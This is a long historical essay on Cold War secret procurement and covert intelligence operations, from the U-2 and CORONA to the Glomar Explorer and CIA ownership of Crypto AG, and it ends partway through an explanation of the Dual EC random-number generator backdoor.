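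The Air Force then wanted its own U-2s. To keep the purchase secret, it transferred the money to the CIA, which ordered 31 more aircraft from Lockheed on its behalf. The CIA thus used a spending power Congress had given it to make a military purchase larger than the original U-2 order.

### Suppliers, Congress and the weather story

The staffing plan of April 1955 provided for 357 people, including 92 CIA employees and 156 contractor employees. Some suppliers outside this group made parts without knowing what they were for. The CIA's Office of Security had to keep many contracts from being traced to the agency, and it decided which company employees needed clearances.

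Ordinary orders could reveal the U-2's existence. Lockheed's Kelly Johnson asked the Kollman Instrument Company for altimeters that worked up to 80,000 feet, but Kollman's existing ones went only to 45,000. Security officers hurriedly briefed several Kollman executives and invented a story that the altimeters were for experimental rocket planes. The Air Force diverted jet engines from its existing production because a separate order might have drawn attention. Shell developed a fuel that would not boil away at high altitude, but making it used up ingredients of the company's fly spray, Flit, and caused a nationwide shortage of the spray.

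Lockheed also used a sham business, C & J Engineering, to take delivery of parts through a post office box, according to the memoir of Ben Rich, who later ran the Skunk Works, the company's secret workshop in Burbank. The CIA had its own companies for other operations. According to an internal CIA paper, they provided cover, disguised where money came from and supplied services that the agency could not buy securely on the open market. They filed federal tax returns and obtained licences because they had to pass as ordinary businesses.

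Dulles first told members of Congress about the U-2 on 24 February 1956, seven months after the first delivery, when he briefed two senators, Leverett Saltonstall and Richard Russell. On their advice he later told two members of the House, John Taber and Clarence Cannon. No one else in Congress officially knew for the next four years. The House subcommittee responsible for the CIA had its first briefing only after the Soviet Union had shot a U-2 down. The four who knew had little to decide, because the contract was nearly a year old when Dulles first spoke to the senators and the money had come from a reserve that needed no new vote.

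In May 1956 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA, gave the public a cover story, announcing that a new Lockheed aircraft would study the jet stream and cosmic rays up to 55,000 feet. Land and James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that if the Soviets brought a plane down, the United States should admit the flights and explain that it was guarding against surprise attack. Officials set the idea aside and decided to keep to the weather story even if the Soviets captured a pilot, which they thought very unlikely. Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalled Dulles's assurance that no pilot would survive a crash.

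On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers and captured him alive. The United States released a cover story about weather research, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that he had the pilot. Pedlow and Welzenbach call the policy of sticking to the cover story disastrous, which suggests they did not write only to flatter their employer.

### CORONA, a satellite cancelled in public

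By late 1957 Eisenhower's intelligence advisers expected the U-2 to be obsolete over the Soviet Union within about two years. On 7 February 1958, according to the National Security Archive, he approved a CIA-led satellite that would photograph the ground and drop its film to earth in a capsule. Bissell ran the project, called CORONA, with Osmund Ritland, the Air Force officer who had been his deputy on the U-2. One reason for bringing in the CIA, according to the agency's *Corona Program History Volume II Governmental Activities* (1976), was its authority to use "unorthodox methods in contracting with industry".

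Lockheed was already designing a reconnaissance satellite for the Air Force under a project the press and industry knew about. Officials therefore cancelled part of that project openly and restarted it in secret. On 28 February the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's new research office, ordered the cancellation in a memorandum that also allowed Lockheed's satellites to make test flights, including some to recover biological specimens in preparation for sending people into space. This became the basis of the cover story. In late March Bissell and Ritland spent three days with the contractors at a motel in San Mateo, California. Among other things, they had to replace the contracts the Air Force had just cancelled.

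The Corona project was partly public because a rocket launch cannot be hidden. The Air Force handled the rocket and the launches, while the CIA secretly bought the camera equipment and managed the cover. According to The Black Vault's *Corona Satellite Discoverer Program*, the public knew the satellites as Discoverer, a scientific research programme. The launches were real and some of the engineering results were useful for spaceflight, so the cover story was harder to disprove than the U-2's.

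Under the April 1958 plan, the programme would make 12 launches, return useful pictures from about June 1959 and end in the spring of 1960. But the satellites failed repeatedly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* describes one flight on which the camera finally worked but the recovery system did not, after which General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, pressed Lockheed and its supervisors for quick results. The next launch, on 29 June 1960, also failed. According to the foreword of Ruffner's *CORONA* (1995), the first success came in August 1960. The programme continued until 1972, and the government kept its pictures secret until President Clinton ordered their release in February 1995.

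### Howard Hughes's mining ship

The most elaborate cover story hid a CIA operation to raise the K-129, a Soviet submarine that had sunk in the Pacific in 1968. According to *The Glomar Explorer* (2012), a review in the CIA's in-house journal, the wreck weighed about 2,000 tons and lay nearly 17,000 feet down, and nobody had ever salvaged a ship from deeper than 245 feet. The agency needed a huge ship and an innocent reason for it to sit over one spot in the ocean for weeks.

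Howard Hughes, an industrialist known for his eccentricity and his many defence contracts, lent his name to the cover story. Grey Dynamics' *Project Azorian and the Quest for a CIA Submarine* retells the public version, in which Hughes had built the 600-foot *Hughes Glomar Explorer* for deep-sea mining. A press release had been enough for the U-2, but here the contractors had to pretend to run a mining business for several years. This deceived people who had nothing to do with Soviet submarines. Other mining companies, and diplomats negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea, took Hughes's interest as a sign that seabed minerals would soon be profitable.

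In August 1974 a giant claw beneath the ship gripped the wreck (Bennett, 2024), but most of the submarine broke away on the way up. The crew recovered one section and the bodies of six Soviet sailors, whom they buried at sea. The Moscow Times' *CIA Admits Cold War Salvage of Soviet Nuclear Sub* calls the value of what they recovered questionable. The CIA began planning a second attempt almost immediately.

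The CIA protected the operation well enough at sea, but a burglary at a contractor's office led to its exposure. In June 1974, shortly before the ship sailed, thieves broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and stole documents, one of which linked Hughes, the CIA and the *Glomar Explorer*. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project Azorian* describes how the agency called in the FBI to get that document back, how the FBI turned to the Los Angeles police, and how the search drew attention. By autumn reporters were hearing rumours. The CIA's director, William Colby, personally asked those who had found out to keep quiet, and for a while they did. The *Los Angeles Times* published part of the story on 7 February 1975, and the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it nationally in March.

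Colby's appeals to the press led to the operation's best-known legacy, a way of answering requests for records. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for records of his efforts to stop publication. The CIA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any. An ordinary refusal would have confirmed that the records existed, which would have tied the CIA to the ship. In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington told the agency to explain its position publicly in as much detail as it could, but did not forbid such answers. As Gizmodo notes, people now call this the "Glomar response", and government agencies still use it for subjects unrelated to submarines.

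Another group requested the Glomar contracts themselves, but in 1981, six years after newspapers reported the story, the same court let the government keep much of the material secret. According to the National Security Archive's *Project Azorian* (2010), the CIA released nothing substantial of its own until February 2010, when it declassified a 50-page in-house article with many deletions. At the time, the agency's review board was still blocking a third of a memoir by David Sharp, who had taken part in the operation.

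### The accident report in United States v. Reynolds

Contractors' families also faced this secrecy in court. On 6 October 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, including three civilian engineers, two of them from the electronics company RCA. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

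The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, even to the trial judge in private, saying that disclosure would harm national security and the development of secret equipment. The judge therefore ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed. In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Reynolds*, the basis of the modern state secrets privilege. It held that where there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, a judge should not insist on seeing the document, even alone. The justices had not read the report either. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial court had awarded.

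The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the RCA engineers, found it through the internet. The report contained very little about the secret equipment. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own instructions required, which was the kind of evidence the widows had needed.

The families went back to court and alleged fraud, but they lost in 2005. A federal appeals court reasoned that the Air Force might have been claiming secrecy for details of the B-29 itself, not only for the equipment on board. That is possible, since the bomber was still in service in 1953, but it does not explain why a judge could not have read the report privately and released the pages about the fire. No judge had checked the report in the original case, which established the rule that later kept many surveillance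 cases out of court.

### The National Reconnaissance Office's building and its savings

The government created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in 1961 to run the spy satellites that followed CORONA, and did not acknowledge it until September 1992. By then the congressional intelligence committees were cleared to see its budget, but two scandals showed that they could still miss a lot.

In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee announced that the NRO was building a headquarters near Dulles airport in Virginia for more than $300 million, and that they had not known the full cost. The aerospace company Rockwell had posed as the owner of the site. The NRO had spread the expense across other parts of its budget instead of listing the building as a single project. A review by the CIA and the Defense Department found no intention to mislead Congress but criticised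 how the office had presented its figures.

A year later newspapers reported that the NRO had also accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money, and by 1996 estimates had risen to nearly $4 billion. Congress had funded satellites years in advance, and when programmes ran late or cost less than expected, the office kept the balance and requested more. The director of central intelligence and the secretary of defense dismissed the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy in February 1996. Unlike the senators in 1956, whom Dulles had not told about the U-2, the committees of the 1990s knew about the agency and its programmes, but the accounts they received did not show how much money it had.

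### The case for secret procurement

Supporters of these methods point to their results. An official NRO study of the office's origins credits the early satellite effort with creating "a model for government-industry cooperation" and with giving policy makers essential intelligence that they could not get elsewhere. An early CIA memorandum on the U-2 argued that the Air Force could hardly take over the project and run it in a similar way, because its purchasing procedures were so different.

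The record on speed partly supports them. The Air Force's own candidate, the Bell X-16, was due no earlier than the spring of 1956, when the U-2 had already been flying for more than half a year. But Johnson had a finished concept and borrowed tools. The CIA told him what the plane had to do and left the technical details to him, which he agreed would save a lot of money. His engineers sat within 50 feet of the assembly line and corrected drawings in pencil. An open project could have worked the same way. Secret funding added freedom from competitive bidding, but it is hard to say how much of the eight months that accounts for. CORONA had much the same leadership, contractor and freedom, yet it produced its first pictures more than a year late. The Glomar operation cost several hundred million dollars and lost most of its target.

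Supporters' better argument is the value of the intelligence. In 1955 observers at a Moscow air show counted more than 30 new Bison bombers, but the Soviets were flying the same ten past repeatedly. Early the next year the Air Force's chief of staff told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s, the comparable American bomber. U-2 photographs helped dispel this "bomber gap". Fears of a "missile gap" followed, and CORONA satellite photographs did much to end them. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25. Without these photographs, presidents would have had to plan against a far larger force, at great expense and perhaps at greater risk of war.

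Yet the secrecy limited who could benefit. Eisenhower could not show the U-2's photographs to the public, so they reassured only him and a few others while the argument about the missile gap continued, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The Soviet government had tracked the U-2 on radar from its first flights over the country in July 1956 and protested within days. Although it did not know everything about the aircraft, for nearly four years it knew more about the flights than almost anyone in Congress. Public silence spared both governments a confrontation that neither wanted.

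These judgements rest largely on figures and dates from the agencies that ran the projects. The agencies' historians had access to files and witnesses that no outsider had, and there is little reason to doubt them on matters such as the price of the U-2. They were less able to judge whether an open competition would have done as well, since nobody held one. The CIA's chief historian, J. Kenneth McDonald, was more cautious than the NRO's study, writing in his foreword to Pedlow and Welzenbach's book that the story of the spy planes "offers no tidy model for imitation".

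## What a leaked CIA history shows about Crypto AG

The CIA also wrote a history of its dealings with Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines, but intended it for its partners in the operation rather than the public. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* traces this history to a 1999 conference in Berlin, where American and German veterans, proud of what they had achieved, decided to write a final report. The CIA finished it in 2004 and called it "Minerva", its code name for the company. The 96-page document summarises a highly classified three-volume study. The agency gave the summary a low classification so that it could share it with Germany's BND. The Germans thought parts of it were inaccurate and compiled their own oral history.

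The German broadcaster ZDF obtained both documents and worked on them with The Washington Post and Swiss television, and they published their findings on 11 February 2020. According to the Post's article, which also ran as the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the reporters read everything but their source let them publish only excerpts. At first, Intel Today's *CRYPTO AG — “MINERVA A History”* (2020) raised doubts about the document, partly because one published sentence confused "ensure" with "insure". But GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence service, found that the history is authentic, although its details about Switzerland are often imprecise and some are provably wrong. The CIA has answered a request for its records on the company with a Glomar response,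 which The Black Vault's *Crypto AG* reproduces.

The CIA history praises the agency's own operation as "the intelligence coup of the century", and it covers events only up to 1995. It is more reliable on who owned the company and who designed its products than on how much the intelligence was worth. The German account agrees with it on ownership and design, even though BND officers wrote that account partly to correct the American one.

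### Hagelin's unwritten deal and the licence of 1960

Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, was a Swedish engineer who had grown rich from the M-209, a portable cipher machine. An American typewriter maker built about 140,000 of them for the US Army during the Second World War. In the early 1950s he was developing the CX-52, whose irregular wheel movement defeated the known methods of attack. At the time, American codebreakers could read most countries' messages, largely because those countries used older Hagelin machines.

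William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's since the 1930s, proposed that Hagelin sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved of, and sell the rest machines whose messages the United States could read. In return, Hagelin would receive up to $700,000 for lost sales. The two men reportedly laid the basis for this "gentlemen's understanding" in 1951 at the Cosmos Club in Washington, according to the National Security Archive.

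Hagelin and the Americans did not sign an agreement. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the fullest account of the affair, describes how an American committee rejected Friedman's drafts because it did not trust Hagelin, and how Hagelin behaved as if it had accepted them. He passed on details of his customers and in 1952 sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52. He liked the United States and hoped for more orders from it, and he knew that the Americans could ruin him by flooding the market with surplus M-209s. But by 1957 unsold CX machines were piling up, and he secretly sold 347 of them to countries on the forbidden list.

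In 1958 NSA handed the matter to the CIA, where Allen Dulles, Richard Bissell and Lawrence Houston, who had arranged the purchase of the U-2, took charge. They nearly bought the company for $2 million, but accountants valued it at less and NSA withdrew its support. On 10 November 1960 Hagelin and the CIA signed a licensing agreement instead. Hagelin kept the company and could sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, while a chart specified what everyone else could buy. Crypto Museum puts his compensation at $600,000 plus $75,000 a year, but the Daily Herald gives $855,000 and $70,000 a year.

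Up to this point the CIA had only kept good machines away from certain buyers. Electronics allowed it to go further, because Hagelin had designed most of the mechanical machines himself and his engineers had almost no experience with circuits. In the mid-1960s NSA designed a deliberately breakable cipher for the company's first electronic model, the H-460. Many governments wanted to buy the machine because it was more modern than what they had.

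### The purchase of 1970

Hagelin was in his seventies, and the CIA worried about what would happen if he died or sold to someone else. In 1967 French intelligence offered to buy the company together with the West Germans, and Hagelin reported the offer to the CIA. Two years later the Germans invited the Americans to join them. The CIA agreed, provided that the French stayed out.

The BND could not pay its half from its own budget and did not want to tell politicians about the deal. It asked Siemens to become the co-owner, but Siemens backed out in December 1969. The Chancellor's intelligence coordinator, who was delighted with the plan, then found the money.

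The two agencies bought Crypto AG on 4 June 1970. Crypto Museum gives the price as 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million, while the Daily Herald gives it as about $5.75 million. The lower dollar figure is probably right, because 25 million francs was worth about $5.8 million at the exchange rate of the time, roughly 4.3 francs to the dollar. The higher figure matches 30 million francs, the most the Germans had earlier expected to pay.

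The buyers hid behind a structure that Hagelin had set up in the early 1950s to save tax. On paper, Crypto AG belonged to a Liechtenstein entity, the Anstalt Europäische Handelsgesellschaft. A local law firm, Marxer and Goop, fronted for it and did not discuss its clients. The real owner was whoever held the bearer shares, which carry no name. In 1970 these shares passed to a German trustee company, which the law firm took to be the owner. The trustee believed it was acting for the West German government's property administration, an office the BND often used as cover. On 12 June the BND transferred half the shares to the CIA in a private memorandum, without the trustee's knowledge.

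Anyone who questioned the participants one by one would therefore have heard several honest but wrong answers before reaching the BND. The law firm may have guessed that something was odd. According to the BND's history, the firm's annual fee was "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance".

Siemens agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked. The story was plausible because Siemens advised Crypto AG on technical and business matters in return for five percent of its sales. The agencies hid their role from most of the staff. Of the new board members, only Sture Nyberg, who ran the company from day to day, knew about the CIA. Sales more than tripled between 1970 and 1975, from 15 million francs to over 51 million, and the two agencies split the profits. The BND did the accounts and handed the CIA its share in cash in an underground car park.

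### How NSA's designs reached the machines

NSA could not openly send its ciphers to Crypto AG, so it worked through Intercom Associates, a cover company whose "consultants" came from NSA and the CIA. These consultants advised Crypto AG's developers directly or passed algorithms to Motorola, the American electronics company, which built them into new products. The agencies told Motorola's chief executive, Bob Galvin, that the work was for US intelligence, but let him believe that Siemens owned Crypto AG.

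The German BND's cipher office gave its designs to Siemens, whose advisory board recommended them to Crypto AG. Managers could then tell suspicious engineers, sometimes truthfully, that an unfamiliar algorithm came from Siemens.

The HC-500 series shows how the arrangement worked. Crypto AG had tried since 1970 to develop an electronic successor to the H-460 and still had no finished machine in 1973. The owners took over the project. NSA supplied the algorithm, Motorola's engineers in Phoenix programmed it into a Motorola microprocessor, and Siemens developed a portable version. Crypto AG began selling the machines in 1977 and had sold more than 1,700 by early 1979.

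### A toy cipher and the real ones

Electronic cipher machines of this period relied on shift registers, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, the bits move one place along the row, the oldest bit drops out as output, and the machine fills the empty cell with the sum of certain other cells, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The wiring determines which cells go into the sum. The sender adds the output to the message bit by bit. The receiver, whose machine has the same wiring and starting bits, adds the same output to the encrypted message to recover the original.

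This toy example is far simpler than anything Crypto AG sold. A register has four cells, which start as 1, 0, 0, 0 with the oldest bit first. Its wiring adds the two oldest bits. Its first eight output bits are 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1. An eavesdropper who does not know the wiring intercepts 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 and guesses that the message begins with the letter A, which is 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 in the standard computer code. Adding the intercepted bits to the bits for A gives her the register's eight output bits.

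She knows that each new bit is a sum of the four before it:

s(t+4) = c₁·s(t) + c₂·s(t+1) + c₃·s(t+2) + c₄·s(t+3)

Each c is 1 if the wiring includes that cell and 0 otherwise. The eight bits give her four such equations, enough to find the four unknowns.

| Four bits in a row | Next bit | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 | 1 | c₁ = 1: the wiring includes the oldest cell |
| 0 0 0 1 | 0 | c₄ = 0: it leaves out the newest |
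| 0 0 1 0 | 0 | c₃ = 0: it leaves out the third |
| 0 1 0 0 | 1 | c₂ = 1: it includes the second |

She can now calculate every later bit and read the rest of the message. With other starting bits she might have to solve the equations together, but that is routine algebra. Making the register longer hardly helps, because she can work out a 100-cell register from 200 known bits. The output also repeats every 15 steps, because four cells can hold only 15 patterns other than all zeros. Yet each cycle contains eight 1s and seven 0s, so the output looks quite random if you only count the bits.

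Real designs combined registers in more complicated ways, so this algebra did not work on them directly. But Peter Jenks, the NSA analyst behind the early electronic ciphers, realised that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose output seemed endless and random but repeated soon enough for NSA's computers to find the pattern. According to the BND's history, the agencies later agreed that a weakness in such a cipher had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone found it anyway, "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

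Crypto AG made secure machines for friendly governments and breakable ones for the rest. NSA usually still had to intercept the traffic and break it, but a job that might have taken months could take seconds. Crypto Museum knows of only one model that sent its key along with the message, although some journalists later believed this was the usual method. That model, a voice encryptor called the CSE-280, hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission. NSA and the CIA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different ideas of how to use the same machine safely.

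### What the agencies could read

Crypto Museum reports that by 1977 NSA was reading about 57 percent of the cipher messages it intercepted, and that it would have read an estimated 29 percent or less without Crypto AG. By 1980 it could read 82 percent of the traffic from the older mechanical machines, half of the CX-52 traffic and 96 percent of the traffic from the electronic machines. It could read about 7 percent of the traffic from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss rival that had refused to cooperate.

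NSA could count the messages it had read, so the 57 percent is fairly reliable. The 29 percent depends on what customers would have bought instead. If they had gone to Gretag, NSA would have lost most of their traffic. But Western agencies also influenced most other manufacturers, including Philips and Siemens, so a customer who left Crypto AG might well have bought another machine that NSA could break. The history may therefore overstate how much Crypto AG contributed.

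Iran was the most productive target. According to Crypto Museum, the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, or 80 to 90 percent of the country's total. The Daily Herald gives 19,000 as the total for the whole Iran-Iraq war, which would make the yearly number much smaller. During the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, President Carter often called NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, to ask how the Iranians were reacting. Inman recalled that he could answer about 85 percent of the time, because Iran and Algeria, the mediator, both used Crypto AG machines.

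The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, so the operation gave the United States only indirect information about them, from what other governments wrote. Accounts disagree about one of the operation's best-known successes. According to the CIA's history, the Reagan administration gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's Crypto AG machines during the 1982 Falklands War. Crypto Museum says that NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy showed the British how to break the ciphers.

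The histories largely avoid the question of what the owners did about crimes they read about. The Argentine navy, which used Crypto AG machines, led the military government's persecution of its opponents. Dover and Aldrich, who put the number of victims at more than 30,000, write that the CIA and the BND could follow the persecution through the manipulated machines. Intervening, or even protesting in detail, might have exposed the source. Nothing published from the two histories shows how the agencies weighed that risk.

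### Engineers who repaired the ciphers

Crypto AG needed good engineers to make products that sold, but they kept finding the flaws. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, fixed a weak encryptor in 1974 after Austrian and Yugoslav customers complained. In late 1976 NSA discovered that he had also fixed the Syrian army's voice encryptors, so NSA could no longer decrypt their traffic. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, who knew who owned the company, fired Frutiger in March 1977. The CIA and NSA were furious with Wagner because they thought a resentful former employee was more dangerous than a difficult current one.

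They had reason to worry, because that same year Frutiger told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and weakened its exports. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and the office proposed buying a suspect machine abroad and taking it apart, but it did not get one until 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match the user manual. The office then concentrated on Switzerland's own machines and had no staff left for the question. The authorities thus had an accurate account from an insider 43 years before the press could prove it, but the investigation failed because the office was slow to get a machine and lacked people to examine it.

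It is unclear how much Frutiger knew while he worked at Crypto AG. According to the CIA history, he worked out the secret himself. In February 2020 he told a Swiss newspaper that he had knowingly cooperated with the CIA and NSA and had left of his own accord, for reasons of conscience.

Jürg Spörndli, an electrical engineer, did not know about the company's secret cooperation with intelligence agencies. When Egypt complained about its teleprinter encryptors in 1978, he designed a repair that made them impossible to break. After an argument inside the company, the Egyptians received NSA's version instead. In February 1979 he found that he could break the new HC-500 machines if he knew 100 characters of the original message, the same kind of knowledge the eavesdropper had in the toy example. NSA hurried out replacement chips. The Argentine navy independently found the flaw that June, and Wagner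 flew to Buenos Aires to offer the same chips.

Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch in 1978, although NSA warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She soon designed a cipher that NSA could not break. Managers noticed only after the company had built 50 machines with it, which they sold to banks to keep them away from governments. Wagner eventually told a few of the researchers that Crypto AG was not entirely free to do what it wanted. They took this to mean that the German government imposed limits, and asked fewer questions. Spörndli's justification was that it might help if the Americans could read dictators' messages, but he later called this "a cheap self-excuse".

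The owners solved the problem by recruiting someone the engineers would respect, a Swedish mathematics professor named Kjell-Ove Widman. Sweden's signals intelligence service had recommended him. In 1979 he came to a hotel in Munich for what looked like a job interview with Crypto AG and Siemens. During the lunch break, a BND officer asked him whether he understood who really owned Crypto AG. He accepted the job on the spot. As "scientific adviser" he met NSA and German codebreakers every six weeks and brought their designs back to Zug. He also reassured customers. After the Falklands War, he told the Argentines that NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that their main machines were unbreakable, and they kept buying.

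### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, flew to Tehran in March 1992, as he had done for years. Iranian officials arrested him on charges that included spying and held him for about nine months. He knew nothing about the company's owners, so he had nothing to confess. Iran released him for $1 million. The BND paid all of it because the White House would not let the CIA contribute.

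Bühler came home in January 1993, traumatised and suspicious. The company dismissed him in March, again against the wishes of its owners, and he began talking to reporters. In March 1994 he appeared on Swiss television, as did Frutiger, whose identity the programme concealed. The Swiss federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe tampering from their own knowledge. The police closed their inquiry in May 1995 without finding out who owned the company.

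The affair ended the partnership between the CIA and the BND. The BND feared a European scandal, and the company no longer made the profits that had once helped pay for other German operations. The partners had also argued for years because NSA wanted to sell equipment whose messages it could read to almost anyone, including NATO allies such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, and the Germans objected. The CIA bought the BND's shares for about $17 million and became the sole owner on 30 June 1994.

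The Americans promised to keep sharing what they read. According to the CIA they did, but a BND officer complained that they changed some of the ciphers so that the Germans could no longer break them. The Germans turned to other partners. In April 2020 the Dutch professor Bart Jacobs revealed Maximator, an alliance in which Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France cooperated on codebreaking. It helped its members read other countries' Crypto AG traffic. The owners never had exclusive access for long, because anyone who understands a cipher's weakness and has enough computing power can exploit it, and several governments could.

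### Why the denials held

On 10 December 1995 The Baltimore Sun published an article on NSA's dealings with Crypto AG. Its reporter, Scott Shane, had obtained the minutes of a meeting at Motorola in August 1975. They listed Nora Mackabee, an NSA cryptographer, under her real name as a representative of Intercom Associates. Crypto AG's chief executive, Michael Grupe, blamed disgruntled employees and called the rest "pure invention". The minutes linked NSA to the design of the machines but did not show who owned the company.

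This was already the third or fourth public warning. In 1982 the author James Bamford described the deal with Hagelin, using papers that Friedman had left to a library. In 1986 President Reagan revealed that the United States had read Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin discotheque, and other governments knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines. When the documents came out in 2020, Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) said the tampering "isn't really news".

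The ownership structure did much to protect Crypto AG, because police and reporters could trace the company's owners only as far as Liechtenstein. A later chief executive even cited the Liechtenstein owner as evidence that no third party could be involved. The agencies also removed documents. NSA took back some of Friedman's papers after Bamford had used them. In 1982 a CIA officer posing as a historian spent several days in Hagelin's study, with Hagelin's permission, and shipped the incriminating files to CIA headquarters.

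Customers had their own reasons to stay, which could make them willing to accept even an unconvincing denial. Dover and Aldrich suggest that Argentina probably suspected the Americans could read its messages but would have minded more if Chile could, and that Pakistan worried more about India. Replacing a whole diplomatic network was expensive, and nobody could guarantee that the next supplier would be any safer. After the Bühler affair, at least half a dozen countries suspended or cancelled their contracts, including Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, but Iran, which had arrested Bühler, resumed buying almost at once.

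### The last years and the sale of 2018

Little is known about the period after 1995, because the history stops there. According to the history, the company would have gone bankrupt by the mid-1990s without American money, and the operation was still "alive and well" at the turn of the century. By then, strong encryption was becoming cheap and widely available in software, so fewer governments needed special machines. Former officials told The Washington Post that intelligence kept coming in, partly because many governments never got around to replacing their old equipment.

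The CIA also owned a second Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec. In 1991, AT&T bought Gretag, the rival that had refused to cooperate, at the CIA's urging. The agency wanted control of the encryptors that banks used for international payments. Gretag had sold that part of its business to Omnisec shortly before the deal, so the CIA already owned it. Neither Gretag nor AT&T knew who owned Omnisec, according to Crypto Museum.

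In 2018 the CIA sold off Crypto AG's assets. Former managers set up CyOne, which took over the work for the Swiss government. The Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought the brand and the foreign business and named his firm Crypto International. He said he had known nothing about the CIA's involvement and felt betrayed. CyOne, whose chief executive had held the same post at Crypto AG for nearly two decades while the CIA owned it, declined to discuss the past.

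### What the Swiss inquiry found

GPDel opened its inquiry two days after the news broke and reported in November 2020. It questioned dozens of witnesses, including former ministers and every former director of the intelligence service. Its most important evidence, files kept in a converted Cold War bunker, showed that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The service collected technical details so that it too could break the ciphers. At first it did so without the Americans' knowledge. Because it had their consent after 2001, GPDel concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what the company did.

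Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any given time, and they told neither the army's commanders nor any defence minister. When the federal police were investigating the Bühler affair, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence agencies were behind the firm. GPDel asked about cryptology in 2007 and 2009. In 2007 it received a fact sheet explaining that many manufacturers weakened their products for the United States and its allies, but it did not learn that a Swiss company was one of them.

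In 2017 Markus Seiler, then director of the merged Swiss intelligence service, refused to accept a written note about Crypto AG. His successor ordered a review in 2019, and in August of that year Viola Amherd became the first defence minister the service told about the company. According to the CIA's history, however, a member of parliament on Crypto AG's board had told an earlier defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, who owned it in 1994. Villiger thought he had spoken with the man about the company but did not remember hearing who owned it, and the board member denied having known. GPDel could not establish whether Villiger had been told. The CIA's history seems to be based on what the company's managers believed.

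GPDel did not find the cooperation illegal, because Swiss law allows the service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign agency to gather information abroad. It objected that officials had made a decision that belonged to ministers, since the company used Switzerland's neutrality to sell its machines. It also acknowledged that the country had benefited. Swiss codebreakers obtained useful intelligence, and checks found no weaknesses in the machines that Crypto AG supplied to the Swiss authorities. Another Swiss manufacturer, which Swiss television named as Omnisec, had sold the government insecure machines.

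The inquiry depended on luck, because the intelligence services had for decades destroyed records or kept them out of the national archive. Between 2011 and 2014 the service destroyed papers from foreign partner agencies that the rules required it to keep for 45 years. The foreign intelligence service's own files on Crypto AG survived, probably in part because a director ordered his staff in 2001 to stop destroying documents. His successor in 2019 had been in the job for more than a year before he learned that the bunker archive existed.

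The people who suffered most from the disclosure had little to do with the operation. The economics ministry suspended the successor companies' general export licences, and the government then put off deciding on individual exports. GPDel found no legal justification for the suspension. In July 2020 a Swiss newspaper reported that Crypto International was about to lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

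## What technical examination shows about weakened encryption

Swiss army specialists never settled whether Crypto AG had rigged the machine they examined, but outside experts have since found weaknesses in a random-number generator in a US standard, in Juniper Networks routers and in police radios. They worked from published specifications or reconstructed secret designs from the products. Their findings show how much effort each weakness saves an eavesdropper and who could use it, but seldom what the company knew or intended.

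### Two points and a secret number

The generator is called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, approved it and three others in June 2006. Software uses such generators to make encryption keys. A generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and at each step calculates an output and a new state from it. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

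Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. There is a rule for adding two points to get another point on the curve, and sP means s copies of the point P added together. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s is 256 bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

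The standard specified two points, P and Q. From its state s, the generator calculates:

output = x(sQ), without the first 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

Here x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point. An ordinary observer cannot get from the output back to s. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then:

d · (sQ) = s · (dQ) = sP

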